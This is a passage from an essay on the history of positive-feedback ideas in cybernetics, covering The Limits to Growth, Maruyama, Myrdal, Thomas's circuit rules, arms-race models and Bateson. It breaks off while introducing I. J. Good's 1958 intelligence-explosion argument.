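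Two positive loops drive the model. More people have more children, and more industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more output, some of which goes into building more capital. Deaths slow population growth, and capital is lost as factories and machines wear out. Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital, which produce 100 units of output a year. If it invests 30 units of that output and 15 units of capital wear out, capital grows by 15 units, or 5 per cent.

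Now suppose that the best ores and oil fields run low, and getting the same materials takes another 15 units of output that would have gone into investment. Investment then only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. If extraction gets harder still, capital shrinks and output falls with it. This is roughly what happens in the model's "standard run", which assumes that the world keeps developing much as it has. Industry declines early in the twenty-first century, food and medical services follow, and population falls some decades later as death rates rise. The authors insisted that such runs showed how the system tends to behave and were not exact predictions.

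Growth also makes a limit arrive sooner than people expect. In the book's example, known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the rate of use around 1970, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 per cent a year. Finding five times as much chromium would extend this to 154 years.

If people noticed a limit in time, growth could level off without a collapse, as it does for the fruit flies. The trouble in World3 comes from delay. If pollution grows by 4 per cent a year and its effects take 20 years to appear, pollution is already 2.2 times the safe level when the first signs of excess arrive. At 1 per cent growth, it is only 1.2 times the safe level. Overshoot is especially dangerous when it lowers the limit itself, as when overworked soil erodes and can no longer support even the population it once did.

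When *The Limits to Growth* doubled the resources in its model, pollution stopped growth instead. Further runs with better technology still ended in overshoot, because relieving one limit let growth continue until it met another. The book therefore recommended weakening the positive feedback loops by holding births equal to deaths and investment equal to depreciation.

### What the economists missed in the model

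Economists objected that the model left out prices, which act as negative feedback, though Wiener had doubted that they could steady a market. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, recycle more, look for new deposits and switch to other materials. Robert Solow argued in *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973) that output per unit of natural resources can keep rising, as output per worker has. If it does, resources need not run out when the model predicted. William Nordhaus, in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), attacked Forrester's earlier model for taking none of its relationships from empirical studies. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Christopher Freeman and his colleagues at the University of Sussex found that enough steady technical progress in the MIT model could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

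On metals, the economists have the better record so far. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals they chose, including chromium, would not rise over ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid, though metal prices swing so much that Simon would have lost in many other decades. But prices can restrain only the use of things people have to pay for. For most of the industrial age anyone could release carbon dioxide for free, so no price rose as it built up in the air. Markets also respond slowly, since a new mine can take ten years or more to open. The disagreement is therefore about whether the correcting loops are fast enough in each case, and World3 didn't have the data to settle that.

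Later comparisons haven't settled it either. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), compared four of the model's scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution leads to collapse and one in which rapid technical progress avoids a collapse, though growth still gives way to decline. A scenario in which society deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst, but the differences were often small, because the four scenarios diverge strongly only after 2020. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's constants to match the data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than before. In Herrington's comparison, however, a scenario without a collapse fitted the data about as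 well as one with a collapse.

### Damping that the data can't show

The same difficulty affects any runaway curve. Suppose that von Foerster's simple equation had included a ceiling, M, that has almost no effect until the population gets close to it:

dN/dt = (N²/K)(1 − (N/M)⁴).

When there are 3 billion people, the extra term reduces growth by only 0.8 per cent with a ceiling of 10 billion, and by 0.05 per cent with a ceiling of 20 billion. The population eventually levels off at the ceiling in both cases, but without the extra term it goes to infinity. The estimates available in 1960 scattered around the curve by about 7 per cent, so nobody could have used them to tell the three cases apart. More data from the distant past wouldn't have helped, since the ceiling has even less effect when the population is small.

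A close fit therefore does not show when damping will set in. Predicting that requires knowing what might cause the damping. Demographers knew something about this in 1960, because births had already fallen in Europe and North America as more children survived. They had reason to expect the rest of the world to follow, though they could not have said in which year.

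## What was Maruyama's second cybernetics, and did he think amplification dangerous?

Richardson, von Foerster and the modellers at MIT mostly used positive feedback to explain how things go wrong. In *The Second Cybernetics*, the Japanese scholar Magoroh Maruyama (1963) argued that it also explains how cities, species and cultures come into being. He complained that researchers in cybernetics had concentrated on how systems return to equilibrium and paid less attention to loops that amplify "an insignificant or accidental initial kick".

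Maruyama called the deviation-counteracting process morphostasis, the keeping of form, and the deviation-amplifying one morphogenesis, the making of form. Biologists already used both words for embryos. The first cybernetics studied morphostasis, and the second studied morphogenesis. In a retrospective published in 1988, he explained that by "second" he had meant only a different kind of cybernetics, though other writers later announced a third and a fourth.

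Maruyama had been writing mathematical papers on the subject since 1957, and an Italian journal published one in 1960. By 1962 he felt "somewhat fed up" with the dominance of Wiener's work on counteraction, so he rewrote the paper without the mathematics. Ten American journals rejected it before *American Scientist* accepted it. By the end of 1987 more than 230 publications had cited it.

The complaint was only partly fair. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had set positive feedback aside in 1943, but Richardson's work on arms races and Bateson's on schismogenesis both studied amplifying loops. Maruyama lists neither man in his references, even though he gives international conflict as an example. He did acknowledge that the idea was older than cybernetics. He emphasized amplification as a general source of structure, whereas engineers had usually encountered it as a fault in a regulator.

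### A city on an empty plain

Maruyama's main example is a large plain that is equally good for farming everywhere. An ambitious farmer happens to settle at one spot, and a few others follow. One of them opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, and someone sets up a food stand next to it. The village that grows there makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms appear around it, and their business eventually turns the village into a city.

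A historian who looked for a geographical cause of the city's position would find none, because the plain was uniform. Maruyama did not credit the first farmer either, who could have settled anywhere. The farmer only started the process, and the feedback loop amplified that start into a city. The city also makes other cities less likely to grow nearby, since each needs countryside to support it, and this makes the plain still less uniform.

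Maruyama concluded that similar conditions can produce dissimilar results. Economists now call this path dependence, meaning that where a process ends up depends on its early accidents. He insisted that this could happen even in a deterministic world, which is true only if "similar" doesn't mean "identical". In such a world, two identical plains with identical farmers would end up with identical cities. But if the plains differ in a way too small for anyone to notice, that can become the main difference between them. A deviation of one part in a million, growing at 10 per cent a year, becomes as large as the original quantity in about 145 years.

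His second claim was that, in a world with chance, amplification can make common what would otherwise be extremely rare. Suppose that two spots on the plain start with one farm each, and 100 newcomers arrive one at a time. If each tosses a coin to choose a spot, the chance that either spot gets 90 or more of them is about 3 in 100 quadrillion. If each instead picks a spot with a probability proportional to the number of farms already there, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. Of the 101 possible splits, 22 give one spot at least 90 newcomers, so the chance is about 22 per cent.

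Real plains are rarely uniform, of course. Many cities stand at harbours or river crossings, where a geographical explanation works quite well.

### Myrdal's push

Maruyama gave much of the credit to economists, above all Gunnar Myrdal. In *An American Dilemma*, Myrdal (1944) described a loop in which white Americans' prejudice led to discrimination that kept Black Americans' living standards low, and those low standards reinforced the prejudice. He thought the two might balance for a time, but only by accident. Any change in either would move the whole system in the direction of the first change, "but much further". He called this cumulative causation.

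The loop could therefore work in both directions. More discrimination would start a decline, while less discrimination, or better jobs, health or schooling, would start an improvement. Even with a loop gain of 0.8, which is too low for a runaway, an initial change of 1 unit would grow to a total of 5.

In 1957 Myrdal applied the idea to poor countries. Economists had long argued that there was no point in raising the incomes of the poor, because they would have more children and end up as poor as before. As Maruyama pointed out, this is a negative feedback loop, and policymakers had used the argument to justify doing nothing. Myrdal described a positive loop instead, in which poverty, bad health and inefficient work make each other worse. A government could push the economy in the right direction for a while, after which the loop would continue on its own and produce far more development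 than the original investment did.

According to The 1991 Project, Myrdal used this argument to support central planning. The argument is weak because a push may not spread far. With a loop gain of 0.3, a push of 1 unit grows to only 1.4 units, and nobody could measure the gain in advance. India's planners pushed their economy many times after 1950, but income per person grew by less than 2 per cent a year over the next three decades. In *What Is Development* (1974), Myrdal wrote that a change upward in one condition leads to others in the same direction "mostly, although not always".

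### Counting the minus signs

Maruyama drew a diagram of a growing city to show how to read a more complicated system. The diagram has seven quantities with arrows between them. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities change in the same direction, as when more garbage leads to more bacteria. A minus sign means that they change in opposite directions, as when better sanitation leads to fewer bacteria. Some of the arrows form loops.

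| Loop | Minus signs | Effect on a change in population |
|---|---|---|
| Population → modernisation → migration to the city → population | 0 | amplifies it |
| Population → garbage → bacteria → disease → population | 1 | counteracts it |
| Population → modernisation → sanitation → disease → population | 2 | amplifies it |
| Population → modernisation → sanitation → bacteria → disease → population | 2 | amplifies it |

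In the migration loop, more people bring more modernisation, which attracts migrants, who add to the population. If the population falls, modernisation and migration fall too, and the population falls further. In the garbage loop, more people produce more garbage, which breeds more bacteria. The bacteria cause more disease, which reduces the population.

A loop amplifies a change if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts it if the number is odd, because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change and two reversals cancel out. The rule also covers both of Bateson's types of schismogenesis. Boasting that provokes boasting has no minus signs, while dominance and submission have two, because each side's assertiveness reduces the other's.

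Maruyama warned that exchange in both directions doesn't prove there is a feedback loop. He imagined an iron company that sells iron to a toolmaker and buys tools from it. If both have plenty of other suppliers and customers, neither company's output depends on the other's. Both may still grow together because a new shipbuilding industry nearby needs iron and tools. Richardson's data on the years before 1914 have the same problem.

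Maruyama also recognised a more important limit, which is that the diagram cannot show whether the whole system amplifies. Three of the four loops do, but the overall effect depends on how strong each loop is. All four pass through population, so their gains can be added. The next table uses invented figures for three cities with the same diagram.

| City | Migration loop | Both sanitation loops | Garbage loop | Total loop gain | Final effect of 1,000 extra people |
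|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | about 770 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 | no limit |

The strengths of the loops can also change. In Maruyama's example, investment adds to capital, which makes more investment possible, but income tax takes more as profits rise and eventually stops the growth. He thought many distinctive cultures had developed in two stages like this. Amplification first made them different from their neighbours, and counteracting loops later kept them different, even where the geography was the same.

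### Does amplification defeat the second law?

Some of Maruyama's claims for amplification were too strong. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an isolated system tends towards more probable states, which are usually more uniform. He described the growth of a city or an organism as going against this law. The usual answer is that an organism isn't an isolated system, but he thought this only postponed the question.

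The usual answer is correct: order can increase in one place as long as total disorder increases. A litre of water gives up about 334 kilojoules of heat when it freezes, which lowers its entropy, a measure of disorder, by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. A freezer releases that heat into the kitchen, along with the electricity it has used, perhaps another 150 kilojoules, and this raises the kitchen's entropy by about 1,650 joules per kelvin. A city likewise takes in food and fuel and gives off heat, so it needs no feedback loop to exempt it from the second law of thermodynamics. But Maruyama was right that the law only allows a city or an embryo to form and doesn't explain how it forms.

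Maruyama explained how embryos develop with a game on a grid of squares, using four types of tissue in different colours. Each tissue adds one cell per turn at each end if there is room. It normally grows in a straight line, turns after four cells of the same colour in a row, and turns left or right when blocked, depending on the colour of the obstacle. Starting from one short tissue of each colour, the pattern is complete after 44 turns and is already fairly complex. He used this to explain how genes can contain much less information than a description of the adult would need, since they only have to contain the rules for growing one.

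This is a good point about genes, but the game doesn't show that interaction creates information out of almost nothing. The same start always leads to the same pattern, so the rules and starting positions are a complete, shorter description of it. The game also has little positive feedback. A tissue adds at most two cells per turn however large it is, and the complexity comes from tissues getting in each other's way.

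### Thomas's rules

The best evidence for Maruyama's revised law of causality came from bacteria. Thomas (1998), in *Laws for the dynamics of regulatory networks*, describes experiments that Novick and Weiner published in 1957 and Cohn and Horibata in 1959. *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting lactose only when a molecule called the inducer is inside the cell. One of those genes makes a pump that brings in more inducer. When there is plenty of inducer outside, some gets in without the pump, but at moderate concentrations a cell that has no pumps can't get the inducer it needs to make them.

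In Thomas's simplified account, the experimenter adds a lot of inducer to a culture and splits it in two. He dilutes one half to a moderate concentration at once and the other about ten minutes later. After 150 generations in identical conditions, the genes are still off in the first half and still on in the second. The two populations are genetically identical, and their histories differ only in that the second half's ancestors spent about ten more minutes at the high concentration.

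A simple equation behaves in the same way. Let x be the amount of pump in a cell, and suppose that

dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x.

The first term is production, which rises with x but levels off, and the second is decay. The two are equal at x = 0, 0.5 and 2. A cell that starts at 0.4 falls to 0, while one that starts at 0.6 climbs to 2 and stays there. Thomas thought biologists had trouble with positive feedback partly because they expected it to produce either nothing or an explosion. Almost all biological processes saturate, so in practice positive feedback produces a switch.

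In 1981 the Belgian geneticist Thomas proposed two general rules about feedback loops, which he called circuits and classified by the same count of minus signs. A system can have more than one steady state only if it contains a positive circuit, and a stable oscillation only if it contains a negative one.

The first rule is easy to prove for a single quantity. Suppose dx/dt = f(x), and an increase in x never speeds up x's growth. Then f never rises as x rises, so it can cross zero at most once. Two separate steady states therefore require some range in which x promotes its own growth.

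Soulé (2003), in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*, proved the rule for systems of differential equations with any number of quantities, using a theorem by Gale and Nikaido that economists needed for a problem about prices. Roughly, if a system has no positive circuit, two different states can't have exactly the same rates of change. It therefore can't have two steady states, because all the rates would be zero in both. The proof excludes certain borderline steady states, and Soulé found a counterexample in which quantities can sit exactly at the edge of their permitted range. His later paper, *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation*, showed that the rule covers such cases too if every substance decays. *The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture* (Katz, 2026) works out conditions under which systems of two quantities obey the rule, including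 some of the borderline cases.

A positive circuit is necessary for several steady states but not sufficient. If the 2.5 in the equation becomes 1.8, x still promotes its own growth around x = 0.6, but the only steady state left is 0. This makes Maruyama's caveat about the strength of loops precise. The rule is less informative in chemistry than in genetics. In a reversible reaction, more X makes more Y and more Y makes more X, so every reversible reaction counts as a positive circuit. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) points out that a network with even one such reaction satisfies the condition trivially.

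### Was amplification dangerous?

Maruyama thought amplification could do harm but did not consider it dangerous in itself. He listed international conflict and mental illness among its effects, and described how a neurotic person's loss of confidence leads to poor performance, which further reduces confidence. But most of his examples are of growth and improvement. In one, moths evolve better camouflage and their predators evolve better ways to find them. This is effectively an arms race, but he presented it as one of the ways evolution works.

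Maruyama's clearest warning was about speed. He wrote that if mutations are too frequent for the size of a population, a trait may spread before the species can find an environment that suits it and before more useful variations develop. The species may then die out or lose its ability to change. He expected evolution to go fastest in several separate colonies with moderate mutation rates and occasional migrants between them, and he thought much the same of human cultures. He therefore relied on variety to protect against harmful amplification. In the retrospective, he regretted that readers had understood amplification at once but hardly noticed what he said about heterogeneity, which he had to write further articles to emphasise.

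His remedy for quarrels and neuroses also differs from Richardson's. Two people may provoke each other until they settle into a pattern that makes both miserable. By then the amplification is over, and the harm comes from the loops that hold the pattern in place. Maruyama wanted the therapist to break the pattern and start a new amplification in a better direction, as Myrdal wanted governments to run the loop of poverty in reverse. On this view, weakening a loop also reduces the good it can do. If the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a one-unit push grows to 1.7 units instead of 5, whether it is harmful or helpful.

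This works best where people can survive a bad outcome and try again. A couple can try again to get along, and a country can change its economic policy, but there may be no second attempt after a nuclear war. The article appeared eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, yet Maruyama only mentioned international conflict in his opening list and never analysed it. He also didn't explain how to tell in advance which direction is good.

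### The inventing machine

Near the end of the article, Maruyama suggested that the second cybernetics could help engineers design a machine that invents. A machine that works by trial and error is flexible but inefficient, because it has no direction. A deviation-amplifying machine would take its direction from the initial kick and develop whatever idea it started with. It would be efficient, and its builders would not have to choose the direction beforehand, but it would keep to that direction once it had started.

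For example, if such a machine is looking for a stronger glue and finds that a little more resin helps, it will keep adding resin and may never test a completely different recipe that would work better. Maruyama therefore proposed combining amplification with randomness and counteraction. Randomness would let the machine search widely, amplification would develop some of the ideas it found, and counteraction would keep it at a relevant idea while the machine brought back others to combine with that one. He thought creative people worked in much this way, because they are open to strange hunches and can elaborate on them.

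He saw persistence as a problem of flexibility, though Wiener had warned three years earlier about machines that persist in a purpose nobody really wanted. The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no design or mathematics. It also doesn't explain how the machine would recognise a relevant idea, which would largely determine what the machine invented.

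## Does the danger lie in the loop or in the goals?

Most of the runaways that the cyberneticians described involve no one with bad goals. In an example from Krippendorff, two countries both want peace, but each slightly distrusts the other's contentment with the balance of power, so both build more and more powerful weapons. Urging them to want peace would be pointless because they already do, but they could escape if each responded less to what the other built. This is the strongest case for thinking that the danger lies in loops and not in goals, and it fits Richardson's result that an arms race can accelerate between two nations with no grievance.

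It would also explain why a change of leaders might make no difference. A new war minister may be gentler than the old one, but if he still answers every ten enemy battleships with eleven of his own, the race goes on at the same pace.

But "eleven of ours for every ten of theirs" is a goal too, at least in the sense that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the word in 1943. The minister compares his fleet with a target and builds until the difference is gone. The psychology text *negative feedback* takes an example of such goal-seeking from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by Miller, Galanter and Pribram. Someone hammering in a nail checks the nail, hits it and checks again until it is flush. The minister does much the same, except that the other side keeps building ships and reopening the gap.

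### Two goal-seekers in a loop

Suppose that one state wants r times as many arms as its rival, the rival wants s times as many as the first state, and both close the gap at speed c:

dx/dt = c(ry − x)

dy/dt = c(sx − y)

Taken alone, each state is stable, like a thermostat. If the rival holds its arms at 100 and r is 1.1, the first state builds up to 110 and stops. If it starts at 130, it disarms to 110. With c at 1 a year, the gap between its arms and 110 shrinks to about 5 per cent of its original size in three years.

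When both states act, the equations are Richardson's with k = cr, l = cs, a = b = c and no grievances. The loop gain, kl/(ab), is rs, so his stability condition becomes rs < 1. In the long run, both sides' arms grow at the rate c(√(rs) − 1).

| r | s | Loop gain rs | Long-run change, with c = 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | grows 10% a year, doubles in about 7 years |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | shrinks 6% a year, halves in about 11 years |
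| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | shrinks 5% a year, halves in about 14 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | grows 2.5% a year, doubles in about 28 years |

In the top row, two states have 100 units each and both want 110, so each is 10 units short. Seven years later they have about 200 each and want 220, so each is about 20 units short. The error has doubled even though both states have been correcting it the whole time.

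The fault is that the two states' goals are incompatible, which we can't see by looking at either goal alone. A state that wants 1.5 times its rival's level starts a race if the rival insists on 0.7 of its level, but not if the rival will accept 0.6. Both states can have at least as much as they want only if the loop gain, rs, is no more than 1, which is also the limit for avoiding a runaway. So in this model the loop gain measures how incompatible the goals are.

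In the model, states disarm as readily as they arm, so their weapons dwindle towards nothing when rs is below 1. Real governments are usually slower to scrap weapons than to order them, so a compatible pair would more likely stop building and keep the weapons it had.

### Can a peaceful state want more than its rival?

A defender of the loop view could answer that the motive is safety, and that r is only what safety seems to require. I think this is right, and it saves part of the argument.

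Suppose both states want only to be safe from attack, and defending is so much easier than attacking that each needs only 40 per cent of its rival's strength. Then r = s = 0.4, the loop gain is 0.16, and there is no race. Now suppose a new weapon lets whoever strikes first destroy a third of the other side's forces. A state that wants to equal its rival after such a strike needs 1.5 times its rival's forces beforehand. Both ratios rise to 1.5, the loop gain becomes 2.25, and arms grow by 50 per cent a year, even though neither government has become more aggressive. Political scientists call this kind of problem the security dilemma.

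So it helps to distinguish a state's final motive from its working target. Krippendorff's two countries can keep their motive, but their targets have to change, perhaps because inspectors have shown each country that the other is hiding nothing, or because both have switched to weapons better suited to defence.

"React less" is also ambiguous. It could mean reacting more slowly, which lowers c, or wanting a smaller ratio, which lowers r. In the equations above, halving c only halves the growth rate, and the race still has no limit. Reacting more slowly can stop the race only if something else reduces arms. Suppose that expense reduces each side's arms by a further 5 per cent a year. With r = s = 1.1, arms then change at the rate 0.1c − 0.05. They grow by 5 per cent a year if c is 1 but shrink by 1 per cent a year if c is 0.4. (The percentage lost to expense may also increase as spending rises,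 as Caspary objected to Richardson.) This is the best case I can make for slowing reactions without changing targets, and it depends on how much expense reduces arms.

### The couple with the swapped controls

Runaway feedback can also happen at home, when a couple shares an electric blanket with a separate control for each side and they pick up each other's controls by mistake. In *Electric Blankets*, a thread on a car owners' forum, one person is freezing and keeps turning the dial up, while their spouse is too hot and keeps turning the other dial down. The poster says this happened to them once and that their parents told the same story. It seems to be household folklore rather than a theorist's invention.

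Suppose both dials run from 0 to 10 and both people are comfortable at 5. Her dial controls the heat on his side and starts at 6, while his controls the heat on hers and starts at 5. They take turns adjusting their own dials, each by as many points as their side feels too hot or too cold.

| Who acts | How far off their own side is | Her dial | His dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 5 |
| He does | 1 too hot | 6 | 4 |
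| She does | 1 too cold | 7 | 4 |
| He does | 2 too hot | 7 | 2 |
| She does | 3 too cold | 10 | 2 |
| He does | 5 too hot | 10 | 0 |

After five adjustments his side is at full heat and hers is off. The loop contains two reversals, one for each person, which cancel by Maruyama's counting rule. (Teaching notes such as *Feedback Control* still use it.)

The couple with the swapped controls is a better example for the loop view than the arms race is. Their goals are compatible, and both could be comfortable all night. Swapping the controls back would fix the problem, but changing the goals wouldn't, because the same small disturbance would still grow if they both preferred 4 or 7.

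Incompatible goals can also exist without a runaway. In *A Stock with Two Competing Balancing Loops, a thermostat*, Van Steen adapts an exercise by Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, in which two goal-seeking loops pull a room's temperature towards different values. If a heater is set to 22 degrees, an equally strong cooler is set to 18, and each works in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature and its own setting, the room settles at 20. Both machines run all day and neither reaches its goal, which wastes electricity but is not a catastrophe. It gets worse if the owners respond to their lasting discomfort by buying bigger machines. The room stays at 20 degrees while the machines keep growing, rather like an arms race between two equal powers.

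### What did schismogenesis assume about people?

Bateson noticed in his 1949 essay on Bali that his theory of rivalry had a hidden assumption about goals. Economists supposed that people maximise value, and he had supposed that they maximise something less tangible but just as simple, such as prestige, self-esteem or even submissiveness. He described the Balinese as maximising neither.

He thought that in this respect the Balinese were closer to other mammals. An animal needs calcium, vitamins and oxygen and can't replace one with another. It doesn't try to get as much of each as possible, since too much may be as harmful as too little. Bateson thought competition led such creatures to chase a single quantity. Once people recognise a situation as competitive, he wrote, their many values shrink to something very simple. If so, the loop partly creates the goals that drive it. A shopkeeper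 may care about his customers, his evenings and his reputation until a rival opens across the street, and then focus on his prices. Bateson argued for this on general grounds and had no record of anyone's values before and after they began competing.

He also imagined how a society might prevent it. He started with a game in which players could go permanently bankrupt, and added an umpire who changed the rules whenever players threatened to pursue any one quantity too far. He then replaced the umpire with a council of all the players, who would meet to protect the game while still competing in daily life. This draws on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, who had argued that no variable in a complex system can keep increasing without causing irreversible change.

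Bateson had found that the goal of maximising something can drive a runaway, but a wish to be slightly ahead can drive one just as well. The states with r = s = 1.1 want only 10 per cent more than the rival has, and would stop if they ever got it. Such a goal is dangerous because it depends on somebody else's position.

### Purposes that see part of a circuit

By the late 1960s Bateson was blaming purpose itself for the danger. In *Conscious Purpose Versus Nature* (1968), he began with an oak wood, where every species can produce more young than there are parents, because a species that couldn't would die out. Positive feedback is therefore everywhere in a healthy wood, and it is harmless as long as predators, disease and competition limit it. But if somebody kills off the thrushes, some other populations will start to grow exponentially.

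People interfere in this way, he thought, because what the conscious mind notices depends on what it wants. Someone who wants D, and who knows that B leads to C and C leads to D, will do B. The plan may work, but it ignores B's other effects and how D feeds back, because the person has treated part of a causal loop as a one-way chain.

Prohibition was one of his examples. When the United States banned alcohol, demand for it created a new profession, the bootlegger, and the police changed to deal with them. By the time people were discussing repeal, the bootleggers and possibly the police had an interest in keeping the ban.

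Bateson worried about the addition of modern technology to this old habit of mind, and about companies, trade unions, political parties and nations, which he called "self-maximizing entities". When a director enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes. Fortunately he can't quite do it, and wider considerations sometimes influence the decision. But the organisation still uses only part of each person, and it may exclude the part that would have noticed the damage.

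This is close to Wiener's warning about purposes that leave out something we care about. But Wiener wanted people to state their purposes better, while Bateson doubted that conscious purpose could repair itself. Bateson put his hopes in love, the arts, contact with animals and nature, and religion, which all use more of the mind.

I am not convinced that purpose is the problem. A good forester has a purpose and also knows what thrushes eat. The people in Bateson's examples go wrong because they don't understand the rest of the circuit, and study can correct some of that. Bateson would probably have replied that people's purposes determine what they study. He complained that medical researchers looked for a solution to polio, found one and moved on to cancer, which left medicine with a bag of tricks and little understanding of the body as a whole. He admitted that some of the tricks were very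 valuable. His main illustration was a parable, which he acknowledged isn't data, in which Adam piles up boxes to reach an apple and ends up without any topsoil.

### Population, technology and hubris

Bateson had to be more practical in March 1970, when he wrote testimony, *The Roots of Ecological Crisis*, for a committee of the Hawaii State Senate. The University of Hawaii was supporting a bill, later passed, to set up a state office of environmental quality. Bateson blamed the threats to human survival on technological progress, population growth and mistaken Western attitudes to nature, which he called hubris.

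Each of the three feeds itself. A larger population grows faster, and more technology speeds up invention. As for hubris, the more people believe in their power over a hostile environment, the more power they seem to have and the more spiteful the environment seems. Each pair also forms a loop:

- A growing population creates a need for new technology, which keeps more people alive.
- Technology makes people more arrogant towards nature, and arrogant people look for more technology.
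- Crowding makes people anxious and sets them against their environment, and their attitudes in turn make every solution to population growth harder.

Bateson's example was the insecticide DDT. In 1939 chemists discovered that it killed insects, and governments wanted it to protect crops and to save troops from malaria. Scientists knew by 1950 that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. But by then, Bateson said, the world had become addicted to it: an industry depended on making it, the target insects were becoming immune, their predators were dying, and the population it had helped to feed had grown.

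Bateson thought all three root causes were necessary for disaster, so correcting any one of them would be enough to prevent it. His diagram doesn't establish this, because its arrows don't show how strongly the causes affect one another. Suppose each cause would shrink by 5 per cent a year on its own, and each of the other two pushes it up by 3 per cent. Together they grow by 1 per cent a year, but if one is removed, the other two shrink by 2 per cent, and Bateson is right. If each would instead grow by 1 per cent a year on its own, removing one leaves the other two growing by 4 per cent. Bateson describes all three as self-promoting, which suggests something more like the second case.

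Bateson saw attitudes as the only possible place to start because he thought nobody could now prevent technical progress and he had no solution for population. He feared that saving so many lives had made world famine possible in the immediate future. He saw that fewer deaths lead to more people, but missed that they also lead, after a delay, to fewer births. He had accused others of the same mistake of overlooking part of the system, and he made it while thinking hard about circuits, which suggests that good intentions towards the whole system don't guarantee seeing all of it. He was also too gloomy about DDT, telling the senators that all fish-eating birds were doomed. Ospreys and bald eagles recovered in North America after governments restricted the chemical.

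### The drinker and the bottle

In *The Cybernetics of "Self"* (1971), Bateson found an escalating rivalry inside one person. He drew on the publications of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) and on about two years of work with a small number of alcoholic patients at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto. Most of them also had another diagnosis, usually schizophrenia, and he feared he had not helped them at all.

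The alcoholic's friends tell him to be strong, and he agrees. He treats the bottle as an opponent and sets out to prove that he can resist it. Symmetrical rivals relax when the opponent looks weak, and once the man has been sober for a while, the bottle no longer seems much of an opponent. Staying sober is no longer a challenge, but having one drink and stopping would be, so he takes the drink. Later he may have to prove something harder, that the bottle can't kill him.

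AA begins by asking the alcoholic to admit that he is powerless over alcohol. In Bateson's terms, this replaces the symmetrical relationship with a complementary one, in which the man is part of something larger than himself and no longer its opponent. The advice to be strong had kept him competing, though Bateson wrote that schismogenesis is "always more powerful than the participants in it".

Bateson's account depends on a goal, although it sounds like the purest form of the loop view. The bottle doesn't react to anything, so only the drinker is trying to win, and AA's remedy is for him to stop trying. The loop also shouldn't escalate by itself. Success reduces his effort, and less effort ends the success, so the feedback is negative and should make him swing between sobriety and drinking. It escalates only if he needs a harder proof each round, which Bateson says happens but doesn't explain.

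Bateson cautioned that his theory might not fit all alcoholics. He praised AA's record without giving figures, and even a good record wouldn't show that the treatment works for the reasons he gave.

Bateson also noticed that AA has a single purpose, to carry its message to alcoholics who want it, and tries to do as much of this as possible. In this respect, he wrote, it is no more sophisticated than General Motors, whereas a redwood forest doesn't maximise anything. His defence was that AA aims at service and doesn't compete with the world around it. I find this persuasive, but it means that, even by his standards, whether maximising one thing is dangerous depends on what the thing is and who will react.

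### Which part would have to change?

A practical way to settle the question in a particular case is to break the loop without changing the goals, then change the goals with the loop intact.

| Danger | Break the loop, keep the goals | Change the goals, keep the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Howling microphone | stops | no goals to change |
| Swapped blanket controls | stops | still runs away |
| Wiener's bottle factory | no runaway loop to break | stops, if the new target is right |
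| Arms race with r = s = 1.1 | stops | stops, if rs falls to 1 or below |

The loop view best describes the microphone, the blankets and much of population growth, since couples who have children aren't aiming at a crowded planet. The bottle factory would go bankrupt even if no rival or customer reacted to it, because one agent with a bad target is enough. Wiener's war machine could likewise start a war alone, because its score left out the cities. An arms race needs both the loop and incompatible targets, and so does Bateson's boardroom if fear of competitors keeps Mr Smith's mind on the company's growth.

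"Loops and not goals" is a fairly good description of what Richardson feared, though his constants k and a contain a target if we read them as above. It doesn't describe what Wiener feared after 1960 or what Bateson feared after 1968.

When a danger depends on both the loop and the goals, governments can change whichever is easier, but the other stays in place. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty set the battleship fleets of the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 3. In the model, r is then 5/3 and s is 3/5, so rs is exactly 1 and the two targets are just compatible. The navies could still react to each other as sharply as before, and they kept competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. In 1934 Japan demanded equality and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Equality makes s equal to 1, so if the American target stays at 5/3, rs rises to about 1.67.

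## Did the idea of an intelligence explosion come from cybernetics?

Unlike an arms race, which needs at least two parties, an intelligence explosion needs only one machine, because each round improves the designer that will carry out the next. The process is so similar to the feedback loops Richardson and Maruyama described that a common origin seems likely. Irving John Good, the statistician who named the intelligence explosion, also belonged to a British cybernetics club.

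Resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because the same mathematics describes a howling microphone and a growing population. A borrowing is documented only if a writer names a source for this particular idea. An unusual technical term shared by two writers suggests a common background. Without either kind of evidence, the safest assumption is that the writers reached similar ideas independently.

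### Good's argument

Good first set out the idea at length in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The lecture was mostly about perceptrons, the learning networks of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was promoting. On the last page of the printed text, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He predicted that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

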